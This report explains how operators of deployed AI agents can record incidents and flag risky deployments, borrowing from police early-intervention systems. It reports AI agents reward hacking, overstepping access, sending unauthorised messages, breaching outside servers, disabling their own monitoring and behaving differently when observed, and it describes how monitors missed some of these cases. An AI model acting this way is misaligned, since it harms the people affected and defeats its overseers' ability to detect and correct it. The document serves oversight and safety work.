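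This experiment is much stronger evidence of a common cause than a case history, because the researchers introduced the fault themselves and observed what followed. It shows that learning a fairly minor kind of cheating can lead to more serious misconduct. How often that happens in ordinary development remains unknown, since the researchers chose exercises that could be cheated and told the model how to do it.

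When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these exercises, it still cheated almost all the time, but its wider misconduct fell by 75 to 90 percent. A plausible explanation is that a model learns it is the kind of system that breaks rules only when its cheating goes against its instructions. Two models could therefore have identical records of cheating but very different chances of doing something worse, so an incident threshold that worked for one might be badly wrong for the other.

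OpenAI's investigation of its own training provides a less controlled comparison. During one training run that contributed to the main model in the Hugging Face incident, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and weaknesses in the system. Some earned rewards by doing so, which made the behaviour more likely. Computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, quoted by Forlini, explains that the scoring program still gives the reward when it misses the cheating.

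OpenAI found that, over the same kind of training, the overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly constant, while the rate of the more serious ones, such as those that shared data with other agents, rose sharply. This is the most difficult finding for a monitoring system to deal with. If agents sent 100 unauthorised messages a week throughout, and the number that shared data rose from one to 20, a rule that counts messages would raise no flag, although the behaviour had become much more dangerous.

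In Chicago, by contrast, detailed information about each complaint added little to simple counts. This may be partly because a police officer's habits change slowly, so a count over several years describes fairly stable behavior. A model in training can change a great deal in weeks. Most deployed agents are not in training, so they differ less from police officers in this respect, but their operators do replace the model from time to time.

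### Signals other than past incidents

An officer's history is useful partly because departments have little other evidence. An operator may learn more about an agent from its current behavior than from its history.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks. One of their measures was an AUC, like the Chicago model's, for how well an agent's stated confidence separates its successes from its failures. Confidence would be a convenient signal because it is available for each task and requires no history. However, they list predictability among the areas that most need research, and they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Their measure also concerns failure at the assigned task, and an agent can be quite sure of finishing a task yet do serious harm on the way.

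For harm, the researchers use a separate score:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

A language model rates each violation's severity as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1). An agent that commits low-severity violations in 40 percent of its tasks scores 1 − 0.4 × 0.25, or 0.90. An agent that commits high-severity violations in 10 percent of its tasks also scores 0.90. Most operators would rather use the first agent, even though it has four times as many incidents. Rabanser and colleagues also report frequency and severity separately, and they keep safety out of their overall reliability average because a good average can hide a rare catastrophe.

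In the Hugging Face incident, an agent's task may have been a better warning sign than its past behavior. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, according to OpenAI. On these figures, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as any other to be discussed there. The incident was also driven mainly by agents that used an exceptionally large amount of reasoning.

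An operator could use that information without any record of earlier faults, by looking more closely at agents that have worked for a long time on a task they may be unable to do. The factor of 47 comes from one test with one set of models, so operators should not expect it elsewhere. But the general pattern is believable, because an agent has less reason to look for a dishonest way to finish a task when it can finish honestly.

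### Serious failures with no small precursor

A sceptic can accept the evidence above and still doubt that minor incidents are a sound basis for oversight. A police officer meets the public hundreds of times a year, so a bad temper has many chances to show in small ways. But an agent's dangerous tendency may depend on a situation that almost never arises. In that case, its record will be clean until the situation arises, and its first incident may be a disaster.

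Anthropic's cases come close to this. The company reviewed about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude might have had internet access during a cybersecurity exercise, and found three incidents across six runs. When it later simulated the circumstances of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. If the simulation is a fair guide, the tendency was strong all along but the opportunity was rare, because it required a misconfigured exercise with no solution inside its permitted limits. Anthropic had never tested that combination before.

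A capable agent might also behave well because it expects somebody to be watching. There is some evidence that models respond to an audience. When questioned about its actions, Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm if investigators told it that no outside observer would see its answers. In the November 2025 study, safety training based on ordinary conversations made the cheating model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in agent tasks. The model may not have been hiding anything on purpose, but judging it by its conversations would have been badly misleading.

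Monitors can miss small faults that precede serious ones. Anthropic ran new monitoring tools over its incidents and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. A small fault accompanied by similar reasoning could easily go unrecorded too.

The agents also moved quickly, regaining internet access on 8 July and running commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July. A police system that waits for three complaints in 12 months would be too slow to help at that pace. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it has improved those tools since the breach and now knows what they would have needed to catch.

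The known cases count somewhat against the most pessimistic version of this argument. OpenAI's agents left traces for two months, and Anthropic says its incidents were worse examples of faults it had already described, with no sign that the models were trying to evade oversight. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 25 incidents in its catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* in which an agent both overstepped its limits and deceived someone. In none of them did the agent effectively disable monitors or erase the evidence, so METR concludes routine monitoring could have caught them all.

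But a catalogue of discovered incidents cannot include one that an agent hid successfully. The absence of such cases is reassuring about the agents that investigators have examined closely, but much less so about more capable ones. The sceptic's argument is strongest where a single action could do irreversible harm. An operator then has to restrict what the agent can do from the start, because the first incident could cause that harm before any pattern appears.

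### What a clean record can show

A clean record gives an upper limit on how often an agent is likely to fail in the conditions it has met. If an agent completes 3,000 tasks without a serious failure, a standard rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials) gives a 95 percent upper confidence limit of about one serious failure per 1,000 tasks. This assumes that future tasks resemble past ones and that the operator would have noticed a failure.

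That limit is not very strict. Suppose a deployment has a hidden flaw that matters only in a situation that comes up once in 10,000 tasks. In that situation, the agent does serious harm 80 percent of the time. It will then fail seriously once in 12,500 tasks on average, so it has a 79 percent chance of completing its first 3,000 tasks without a serious failure. If 100 of a company's 1,000 deployments have this flaw, about 79 of them will still have clean records after 3,000 tasks each, as will the 900 sound ones. Among deployments with clean records, the share with the flaw will have fallen only from 10 percent to 8 percent. Yet if the flawed deployments together handle a million tasks a month, the company should expect about 80 serious failures a month.

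Creating the rare situation deliberately is far more informative. An agent that does harm 80 percent of the time would pass five such tests in a row only about once in 3,000 attempts. But the agent may behave differently in a test. In Anthropic's simulation, the two newer models took harmful actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated. This was true, so it is hard to know what they would have done in a real system.

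A clean record is also specific to the instructions and tools the agent ran with. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how readily a model would attack computer infrastructure during the same kind of test. The model's tendency to do so could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software. A customer's deployment might therefore run safely for months on a model that would be dangerous in a barer set-up, and alarming behaviour in that set-up may overstate the danger to the customer.

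Finally, the record covers only monitored activity. Before July, OpenAI was using a model to review its internal coding agents, and AI News described this system as reading the full history of each session. The system had found common minor faults but no scheming or sabotage. OpenAI monitored agents' reasoning in most of that coding work and in many of its largest training runs, but not in the cybersecurity tests from which the agents reached Hugging Face.

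## Deciding what counts as an incident and whom to charge it to

Suppose an insurance company's AI claims agent tries to open a blocked website 40 times in one afternoon. One operator might record 40 incidents, another might record one, and a third might record none because the filter blocked every attempt. The same threshold could then flag the agent at one company and miss it at another. So before choosing a flagging rule, an operator has to decide what to record as an incident and which monitored unit to attribute it to.

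### A short list of types

AI incident databases often sort entries by the harm caused, which is less useful for forecasting because forecasting depends on shared causes. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) is closer to what an operator needs because it requires each entry to describe the mechanism behind the agent's failure.

For the insurance company, five types might be enough. The examples are invented.

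| Type of incident | Example |
|---|---|
| Exceeding its access | The agent reaches a blocked page through a translation service |
| Misreporting its work | The agent reports a test that it never ran |
| Weakening oversight | The agent switches off a log to speed up a job |
| Making a change that is hard to undo, without approval | The agent deletes old claims to free up space |
| Exposing private data | The agent pastes a customer's address into a public form |

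Ordinary mistakes, such as a date in the wrong format, can go in a separate record of quality problems.

Evidence from the Chicago police suggests that a short list of incident categories predicts misconduct almost as well as a detailed one. Stoddard and colleagues found that a model using 30 plain counts had a recall of 16.4 percent for off-duty misconduct when it flagged 5 percent of officers. Adding broad categories, such as off-duty complaints or low-level uses of force, raised recall to 18.7 percent, and adding hundreds of finer details raised it only to 19.1 percent. For on-duty misconduct, recall with the broad categories was also within one percentage point of recall with the detailed ones.

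A short list of incident types also makes the counts easier to use. If an operator spreads 20 incidents over 40 types, most types will have one incident or none, and patterns will be hard to see. Reviewers are more likely to agree on an incident's type when they choose from five types than from 40.

But agents change faster than police work does, so any list of incident types will go out of date. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* points out that a list organised by technology and written before modern language models would now put most incidents under "other". An operator should therefore keep a short description of each incident and a link to the full log, so that someone can reclassify old incidents when the list changes.

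### Severity and near misses

Incidents need to be classified by severity as well as type. In OpenAI's training runs, for example, only a count separated by severity would have shown the rise in serious unauthorised messages.

It helps to give each incident two severity ratings, one for the harm it did and one for the harm it could plausibly have done with worse luck. Gomez and colleagues describe a case where the two differ. Security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million tokens that software uses to log in. On a scale of one to five, the actual harm rated two or three, but it could have reached four or five if criminals had found the database first.

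Moltbook was a near miss, an event that would have done serious harm if luck or a safeguard had not prevented it. Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether near misses count. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, the AI Incident Database includes them, while the definitions in the EU's AI Act and from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development mostly require actual harm. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) started from 3,754 records in two public databases and excluded cases in which the agent caused no actual failure or harm. That exclusion is reasonable in a study of how failures happen, but it would make a monitoring system discard most of its evidence.

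OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents shows how few incidents might remain once deliberate tests are excluded. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that, over five months and tens of millions of sessions, no real session triggered an alert at the highest severity. About 1,000 sessions, fewer than one in 10,000, triggered moderate alerts, and many of those came from staff deliberately provoking the agents. An operator should label incidents from such tests and exclude them from a deployment's ordinary count, so that teams don't get worse records for testing more carefully.

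A blocked attempt to exceed a limit should count as an incident, because the agent would have exceeded the limit without the filter. But forty such attempts in one afternoon are better recorded as one incident, with a note of the number of attempts. They probably have one cause, and counting each separately would let a single run outweigh months of other evidence.

Stopping to ask for help should not count as an incident. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that when a system notices a gap in its reasoning and hands the decision to a person, the operator should treat this as a success. If every request for help were recorded as an incident, the team running the agent would have a reason to set it up to ask less often.

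### Small harms that add up

Gomez and colleagues designed their framework to decide which AI incidents need an international response. Its eight criteria include whether AI contributed to the event, how severe the harm was and whether the harm crossed borders. They applied the criteria in order to ten cases, using the evidence available at the time of each. Five cases would have been escalated, two would have led to a lower-level alert and three would have been discarded.

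The framework worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear cause, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used AI. It worked less well for harm made up of many small incidents. Users of the chatbot Grok, for example, created sexualised images of real people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. A single image might rate only two or three for severity, and none would have been escalated on its own. The case qualified for escalation because one of the framework's criteria required assessors to group incidents with the same root cause and rate them together.

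Even the combined rating needed some judgement. By the severity scale's written descriptions, the Grok case reached level three in several categories of harm but level four in none, and the scale had no method for adding them up. The test also covered only ten cases, chosen to represent serious kinds of risk, so it cannot show how many false alarms the grouping would cause in ordinary use.

The Grok images harmed people as they accumulated, whereas an agent's minor incidents may do almost no harm even in total and matter mainly as a warning. But in both cases, somebody has to group the incidents by probable cause before a pattern can appear. Gomez and colleagues note that European financial rules already require banks and other firms to combine computer incidents that share a root cause.

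### Runs, deployments, versions and fleets

In policing, the monitored unit is nearly always the officer. For AI agents, there are at least four possible units, including the run, which is one attempt at one task, and the fleet, which is all the agents an operator has in use.

| Monitored unit | What its count is good at finding | What its count tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Run | An agent that is going wrong now | Patterns across tasks |
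| Deployment | Bad instructions, permissions or tools | A flaw spread thinly over many deployments |
| Model version | A flaw that all its copies share | One badly configured deployment |
| Fleet | A general rise in incidents | Which model or deployment is responsible |

Suppose a company has 200 deployments of one model version. Each exceeds its access about once in 20 months, so the company expects about ten of these incidents a month across all deployments. Then the developer updates the model, and the next month 50 deployments have one incident each. A rule that flags any deployment with three incidents in a month would flag none of them, even though a rise from about ten incidents to 50 would almost never happen by chance.

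Waiting would not help much, because if incidents continued at five times the old rate, the rule of three would flag, on average, fewer than one of the 200 deployments a month.

A count for the whole model version has the opposite weakness. Suppose the model is sound, but somebody gives one deployment far too many permissions and it begins to average three incidents a month. The company's expected monthly total rises only from ten to about 13. A total of 13 or more would occur by chance in about one month in five, so nobody would have much reason to investigate, but the rule of three would flag that deployment in 58 percent of months.

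The company can avoid choosing between these units by labelling each incident with its run, deployment, model version, instructions and tools, then counting at several levels. The labels also help find the cause. If 45 of the 50 deployments with an incident use the same document-search tool, but only a quarter of all deployments do, the tool is a more likely cause than the model.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* lists as an open question whether one failure that recurs across many deployments is one incident or many. For monitoring, it makes sense to record both counts, for example as one suspected fault with 50 occurrences. The number of occurrences shows how far the fault has spread, and treating it as a single fault keeps teams from investigating it separately.

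Shared faults also make it less useful to have agents check each other. If each of two agents misses a certain kind of error 10 percent of the time, having one check the other's work reduces the combined rate to 1 percent only if they fail independently. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents running on the same model tended strongly to fail together, in which case the combined rate could be much closer to 10 percent.

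### What to do with the record after an update

When an operator replaces the model behind a deployment, erasing the old incidents would be a mistake, because any team could then clear a bad record by installing an update. Keeping the old count unchanged is also wrong, since it penalises a team for a fault it may have fixed.

Pan and colleagues suggest treating an update as a repair, giving it a version number, and comparing failures before and after it. The comparison needs more tasks than managers may expect. Suppose the old version had 12 incidents in 4,000 tasks, or three per 1,000, and the new version completes its first 500 tasks without any. If the incident rate had not changed, the operator would expect 1.5 incidents in those 500 tasks and would have a 22 percent chance of seeing none. The chance of seeing none in 1,000 tasks would be 5 percent.

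After an agent is updated, a reasonable policy is to start a new incident count but keep the deployment under its old level of scrutiny until the new version has done enough work to show an improvement. The operator can speed this up by giving the new version the tasks that caused the old incidents. Passing them would suggest an improvement, though the update may have fixed only those cases.

Other parts of a deployment change besides the model. A team might edit the instructions every week, and if the incident count restarted each time, it would never cover enough tasks to be useful. The operator could instead set aside only the incidents that a change might plausibly have affected. New instructions about writing style, for example, are no reason to set aside an incident in which the agent used another team's password.

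Police departments have often discarded old records too quickly. Stoddard and colleagues cite a review of 178 police union contracts, at least 87 of which limited the use of an officer's disciplinary history. Some required the department to destroy records as soon as six months after the event. An AI agent has no career to protect, but its logs may contain users' private data. An operator can protect that data by deleting full transcripts after a time and keeping a short incident record without personal details.

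### Dividing by exposure

Tests of driverless cars in California show how far raw counts can mislead when some units are busier than others. Companies there must report each disengagement, when a car leaves autonomous mode. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements from four companies between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo had the most, with 224, while Zoox had 58. But Waymo drove far more miles. Its rate was the lowest of the four, at 0.083 per 1,000 miles, and Zoox's was the highest, at 0.593.

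Many police systems still rely on raw counts. Worden and colleagues observe that the usual threshold, a number of events within a set period, does not account for an officer's assignment. The Los Angeles police have used ratios, such as uses of force per arrest, to adjust for exposure.

The effect on a flagging rule can be very large. Suppose a rule flags any deployment with three or more incidents in a month, and two deployments each average one incident per 1,000 tasks. One does 500 tasks a month and averages 0.5 incidents, while the other does 5,000 and averages five.

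The expected number of incidents in a month, usually written λ, is the rate multiplied by the number of tasks. That gives 0.5 for the quiet deployment and 5 for the busy one. If incidents occur independently, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of three or more, by subtracting the chances of zero, one and two from 1:

P(3 or more) = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2)

Quiet deployment: 1 − 0.6065 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.125) = 0.014

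Busy deployment: 1 − 0.00674 × (1 + 5 + 12.5) = 0.875

The rule flags the quiet deployment in about 1.4 percent of months and the busy one in about 87.5 percent, although the two deployments are equally reliable. Reviewers would soon learn to ignore flags on the busy one.

Setting the threshold as a rate would correct this but create the opposite problem. Suppose the rule flags any deployment with at least five incidents per 1,000 tasks. A deployment that does 100 tasks a month would be flagged after a single incident, which happens in nearly one month in ten at the normal rate. The busy deployment would need 25 incidents, and even if its true rate tripled, it would reach 25 in only about 1 percent of months.

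A better method is to compare each deployment's count with the number expected for its exposure, and ask how unusual the difference is. At its normal rate, the quiet deployment would have three or more incidents in only 1.4 percent of months. A count of 11 or more would be about as unusual for the busy one. If both rates tripled, the busy deployment would reach 11 in about 88 percent of months, but the quiet one would reach three in only 19 percent. An operator can adjust for a lack of data this way, but will still take longer to detect a fault in a deployment that does little work.

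These figures assume that incidents are independent, but real ones tend to cluster. For example, one broken tool can cause five incidents in an afternoon. In the driverless car data, the variance of the monthly counts was about twice what the Poisson distribution predicts for Waymo and three times for Pony AI. The Poisson distribution fitted the other two companies' counts well. An operator whose incidents cluster will get more flags by chance than the formula predicts, so it should check the formula against its own past counts.

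It also has to choose the unit of exposure. Tasks are easy to count, but one task may take five steps and another 500. Pan and colleagues suggest counting tool calls or hours of work. For some types of incident, it is better to count the opportunities for one to occur. An agent that never handles payments cannot make an unauthorised one, so including its work in the total would make the payment agents look safer than they are.

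Any denominator used to calculate an incident rate can mislead. A police officer who makes many unnecessary arrests will have a lower ratio of uses of force to arrests. Similarly, an agent that makes hundreds of pointless tool calls will have fewer incidents per call. The number of tasks people assign to an agent is harder to inflate, so it is a sensible default denominator, with tool calls as a check.

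### Finding the incidents that nobody recorded

The exposure figure has to cover the same work as the incident count. Suppose a deployment completes 10,000 tasks, and the operator monitors 2,000 of them and records ten incidents. The best estimate of the incident rate is five per 1,000 tasks, provided the monitored tasks were typical. Dividing by all 10,000 tasks would give only one per 1,000. Each record should therefore include the share of work that a person or an automated monitor checked.

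Automated monitors also miss things that people notice, so an operator that accepts only automated alerts will probably miss some incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites research on generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. Those incidents were faults in running services, so the share for misbehaving agents may be quite different.

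Some of the missing incidents will be visible only to outsiders. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on a public German wiki for software developers that OpenAI's agents had written to. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers reconstructed deleted pages from its edit history, a record that OpenAI did not keep, and OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. An operator is more likely to hear about such discoveries if it publishes a contact address and identifies its agents to the websites they use.

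Users may also reveal a fault without reporting it, for instance by asking an agent why a file has disappeared. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to search users' responses for such evidence, including evidence of faults the developer had not thought to look for.

With two sources of incident reports, it is possible to estimate how many incidents both missed. Suppose a monitor finds 40 incidents in a month and users report 20, of which the monitor had already found 15. The monitor caught three quarters of the incidents that users reported. If it also caught three quarters of the incidents users did not report, there were about 53 incidents in total (40 ÷ 0.75). The two sources together found 45, so both missed about eight.

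That estimate is probably too low, because obvious incidents are easy for both users and monitors to find. The same caution applies to OpenAI's statement, reported by SecurityBrief New Zealand, that its monitor flagged every interaction employees had separately reported. This is a good result, but employees may have noticed mainly the incidents that any monitor would catch.

### Why people leave incidents out

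Gomez and colleagues argue that AI developers are usually the only ones who can see a hazard before it causes harm, and that they have the least incentive to report it. The same can be true of the team that runs an agent inside a company.

A biased record can do more damage than an incomplete one. Stoddard and colleagues consider the possibility that investigators are less likely to sustain complaints against officers with "clout", meaning influence in the department or city government. A model trained on those findings might learn to identify officers without influence instead of officers who behave badly, although Chicago's records were still useful for prediction. A company would face the same risk if its most powerful teams could reclassify their own incidents as harmless.

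One safeguard is to have somebody outside the team decide the type and severity of each incident. Another is to review a random sample of runs from every deployment, including those with no alerts. If these reviews find as many faults in a deployment with a clean record as in one with a long list of incidents, the difference in their records probably comes from reporting.

It also helps if reporting has little downside for the people who do it. Gomez and colleagues point to international aviation rules, which require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame. A company could follow that example by keeping incident counts out of bonuses and performance reviews.

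### Records that the agent cannot alter

An agent may also interfere with the record. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents running on its models had weakened the systems that monitored them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). An operator should therefore not rely on a log that the agent can edit, or on the agent's account of what it did.

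Pan and colleagues recommend sending an agent's tool calls, outside messages and requests for passwords through a separate checkpoint that the agent cannot disable or change. The checkpoint is also a good place to write the log, because it handles each action before it takes effect. The operator can store the log under an account the agent cannot access, and let investigators add corrections without deleting the original entry.

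A log written by a later check is less complete. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns developers that an action may already have finished by the time the monitor identifies a concern, and that stopping the agent does not undo it. The incident record should state whether the action was completed, because an alert alone does not show whether the action caused damage or was a near miss. Developers can have OpenAI's alerts sent to a system their own team runs, which gives them a second copy outside the agent's working environment.

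Missing data should trigger a check. If a deployment completes 300 tasks and the log contains only 280, the operator should treat the gap as an incident until somebody explains it. An unusually clean record should also prompt a check. The busy deployment in the earlier example averages five incidents a month, and at that rate a month with none would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time. The agent may have improved, but somebody should first confirm that the monitor is still running.

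## Choosing the rule that raises a flag

Once an operator has a reliable record of incidents, it needs a rule for deciding when to flag an agent. Most police departments use fixed counts, such as three complaints in twelve months. Some compare each officer with colleagues or divide one count by another, and a few have tried statistical models. Factories have long used another method, the cumulative sum chart, which suits AI agents well.

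### Fixed counts

In 2014 Worden and colleagues surveyed police agencies that had run an EIS since at least 2007, and 243 of them described their systems. The most common rule for complaints, used by 51 agencies, flagged an officer after three in twelve months. Another 18 agencies flagged an officer after two complaints in the same period, and eight waited for five. For uses of force, two agencies flagged an officer after a single use in twelve months, while another agency waited for 15.

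The imaginary force of 1,000 officers from earlier shows how much these differences matter. In it, 100 troublesome officers average 1.2 complaints a year and 900 ordinary ones average 0.3. Agencies in the survey used all three rules below.

| Rule | Troublesome officers flagged in a year | Ordinary officers flagged in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Two complaints in 12 months | 34 | 33 |
| Three complaints in 12 months | 12 | 3 |
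| Three complaints in 3 months, checked each quarter | 1 or 2 | Almost none |

A department that switched from the first rule to the third would go from 67 flags a year to one or two, even if nobody behaved differently. Worden and colleagues found no consensus on the right thresholds and no research showing that the usual ones predict anything accurately. Popularity is therefore no reason for an operator to copy the threshold of three in twelve months.

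Fixed counts do have the advantage that anyone can check them. A flagged officer can count the complaints, and so can a team whose agent was flagged. The main weakness of fixed counts, apart from ignoring exposure, is the sharp cutoff at the end of the period. Three complaints spread over 364 days raise a flag that the same three spread over 367 days would not.

Denver reduced this problem by using several periods at once. An officer reached a review limit with three complaints or uses of force in a quarter, five in six months, or six complaints or seven uses of force in a year. Such a rule can catch both a sudden burst of incidents and a slow accumulation, but each added period also makes a flag by chance more likely.

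### Peers and ratios

Worden and colleagues also studied six agencies closely. One, which they call Chester, compares each officer with others in the same unit and on the same shift. It gives each kind of risky activity a weight, then flags officers who are at least one standard deviation (a measure of how widely the counts vary) above their group's average and who have activity in a second category. A sustained complaint also raises a flag.

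One standard deviation is a low threshold. If the counts followed a bell curve, about one officer in six would exceed it, though requiring a second category removes some of them. Chester's system flagged many officers whose records, on review, showed no pattern that called for intervention.

Peer comparison deals with a common complaint among the supervisors Worden and colleagues interviewed, that fixed counts flag good officers on busy shifts and miss bad ones on quiet shifts. It works only if the peers do similar work. Some beats are much rougher than others, even within one precinct and one shift, and Worden and colleagues call defining the groups "devilishly difficult".

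An operator of AI agents can sometimes avoid this difficulty by assigning incoming tasks at random to two deployments, which a police chief could not do with emergency calls. The deployments' workloads will then be alike on average, so a lasting difference in incidents must come from the deployments themselves.

But peer comparison can miss a rise in incidents across the whole group, and this weakness is much worse for agents than for officers. Suppose five deployments do the same work. In one month, four of them have one incident each and the fifth has six. The average and the standard deviation are both two, so the fifth deployment is well above Chester's threshold. Then the developer updates the model they all share, and the next month all five have six incidents. The average is now six, no deployment exceeds it, and the rule raises no flag. A peer rule for agents therefore needs to be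 paired with a rule that compares the whole group with its own past.

Small groups cause another problem. An extreme count raises both the average and the standard deviation of its own group, so in a group of five, no member can be more than two standard deviations above the average. An operator that set the threshold there to reduce false positives would never get a flag.

The agency called Potsdam uses fixed counts along with a ratio. The ratio rule flags an officer who uses force at least once for every five arrests over six months, or whose ratio is at least three times the shift average. The ratio accounts for how many arrests an officer makes, but like any rate it is unreliable when the numbers are small. An officer who used force once in four arrests would meet the one-in-five threshold, while one who used force 19 times in 100 arrests would not, even though there is far more evidence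 about the second officer. Requiring a minimum number of arrests, or of tasks for an AI agent, would prevent the oddest results.

To Worden and colleagues, peer comparisons seem better than fixed counts, and ratios may be better too, but they had no evidence on how well either predicts misconduct.

### Statistical scores in Charlotte

The best-documented attempt to replace thresholds with a statistical model took place at the Charlotte-Mecklenburg Police Department in North Carolina. The department developed its original threshold system in 2005, according to its *The Evolution of Early Intervention Systems (EIS)* (2024). The system used typical rules, such as flagging officers with more than three uses of force in 90 days. In *Identifying Police Officers at Risk of Adverse Events*, Carton, Helsby and colleagues (2016) worked with the department to test whether a model could do better.

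Their model predicted which officers would have an "adverse event" in the next year, meaning a sustained complaint, an unjustified use of force, a preventable accident or a similar finding by internal affairs. Minor matters such as misuse of sick leave did not count. The researchers computed 432 features for each officer from records that included 14 million dispatch records, 1.6 million traffic stops and 350,000 arrests. Some features were simple counts, while others captured sudden changes in an officer's activity, differences from colleagues on the same beat, or recent exposure to stressful calls such as suicides.

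The best model was a random forest, which combined 50 decision trees, each built from a different random sample of the data. Carton and colleagues trained it only on records from before a given date, then compared its predictions with what happened afterwards. The Chicago study had instead held back a random third of the officers for testing. Testing on later data is better suited to an operator of AI agents, who will have to build a rule from last month's records and apply it to next month's agents.

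| | Old thresholds | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, had an adverse event | 43 | 48 |
| Flagged, had none (false positives) | 624 | 427 |
| Not flagged, had an adverse event (false negatives) | 40 | 35 |
| Not flagged, had none | 802 | 999 |

False positives fell by 32 percent, and false negatives fell from 40 to 35, or 12.5 percent. The paper's introduction mistakenly gives the 32 percent figure for false negatives. Recall rose from 52 to 58 percent, and precision from 6 to 10 percent.

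The old thresholds look very weak in this table. They flagged 667 of 1,509 officers, or 44 percent, and caught 43 of the 83 who went on to have an adverse event. Flagging that many officers at random would have caught about 37. The new model flagged 475 officers and caught 48, compared with 26 expected by chance. The model was clearly better, but part of its advantage came from being compared with a rule that did only slightly better than chance.

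Later results differ. Helsby, Carton and colleagues (2018), in *Early Intervention Systems: Predicting Adverse Interactions Between Police and the Public*, reported 75 percent more true positives and 20 percent fewer false positives, and called these results preliminary. *Police Project Update*, from the Data Science for Social Good fellowship programme where the work began, reported 10 to 20 percent more true positives and at least 50 percent fewer false positives. Moving any scoring model's cut-off can trade one kind of gain for the other, so these figures need not conflict, but they make it hard to say how large the improvement was. A fairer comparison would have both systems flag the same number of officers.

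The developers also built a version for Nashville, where flagging 30 percent of officers would have identified 80 percent of those who later had an adverse event. Nashville began using its model in autumn 2017 and Charlotte followed in March 2018, according to Naveed, Ackermann and colleagues (2018).

Worden and colleagues object that Charlotte's model may predict the wrong thing. It predicts single events, and some of its features simply measure how often an officer meets the public, so it may flag a good officer on a hard beat and miss one with a pattern of rudeness that never leads to a formal finding. Whether to adjust for exposure depends on what the flag is for. An operator who wants to find faulty deployments should adjust for it, but one who wants to know where the next serious failure is likely should let exposure raise the score, since a busy payment agent is more likely to cause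 one.

Carton and colleagues also tried to predict which individual dispatches would end in an adverse event. They compared 929 that did with 8,361 that did not, training on earlier years and testing on later ones. A model that used only features of the call itself, such as its type and priority, did about as well as the full model, and without those features the model did no better than chance. The researchers had raised the share of adverse events from about one in 10,000 to one in ten to make the analysis possible, so the accuracy would not carry over to real dispatching. Still, the importance of the call's features resembles OpenAI's finding that trouble concentrated on tasks its models had never solved, and it suggests scoring an agent's tasks as well as its record.

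Most operators will not be able to train such a model at first. The Charlotte comparison included about 1,500 officers, but only 83 had an adverse event in the period, which left few cases for training and testing. Carton and colleagues doubt that small departments have enough cases, and an operator that has had two serious failures certainly has too few. It could predict something more common, such as moderately severe incidents, but this assumes that those incidents share causes with the serious ones. The Chicago data also suggest that a simple count achieves much of what a model can.

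### The cumulative sum chart

An operator receives a deployment's record week by week and wants to know as soon as possible whether the incident rate has risen. Statisticians call this sequential change detection. Pan and colleagues recommend it for monitoring AI systems after deployment, and the cumulative sum chart is one of the simplest methods.

Suppose an agent normally has two incidents a week, and four would worry the operator. The operator keeps a running total that starts at zero. Each week, the operator adds that week's incidents and subtracts 2.885, resetting the total to zero if it falls below zero. If the total goes above 5, the operator raises a flag.

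| Week | Incidents | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 + 2 − 2.885 = −0.885 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 + 3 − 2.885 | 0.115 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.115 + 1 − 2.885 = −1.770 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 + 4 − 2.885 | 1.115 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.115 + 5 − 2.885 | 3.230 |
| 6 | 4 | 3.230 + 4 − 2.885 | 4.345 |
| 7 | 6 | 4.345 + 6 − 2.885 | 7.460 |

The chart raises a flag in week seven. A rule that required seven incidents in one week would never have raised one, because no week had that many.

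The number 2.885 comes from asking how strongly each week's count favours the worrying rate over the normal one. Under the Poisson distribution, the chance of x incidents in a week with an average of λ is e^(−λ) × λ^x ÷ x!. Dividing the chance at a rate of four by the chance at a rate of two gives

e^(−4) × 4^x ÷ (e^(−2) × 2^x) = e^(−2) × 2^x

Evidence from separate weeks multiplies, so it is easier to take logarithms and add:

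x × ln 2 − 2 = ln 2 × (x − 2 ÷ ln 2) = 0.693 × (x − 2.885)

Three or more incidents in a week are therefore evidence for the worrying rate, and two or fewer are evidence against it. For any other pair of rates, the number to subtract is the difference between the rates divided by the logarithm of their ratio.

This also lets the reader interpret the limit as a strength of evidence. Each point on the chart doubles that strength, so a total of 5 means that the counts since the chart was last at zero are 2^5, or 32, times as likely at four incidents a week as at two. By week seven, they were about 176 times as likely.

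The floor at zero stops an agent from building up credit. Without it, a year at the normal rate would lower the total to about −46. If the rate then doubled, the total would take about 46 more weeks to reach the limit.

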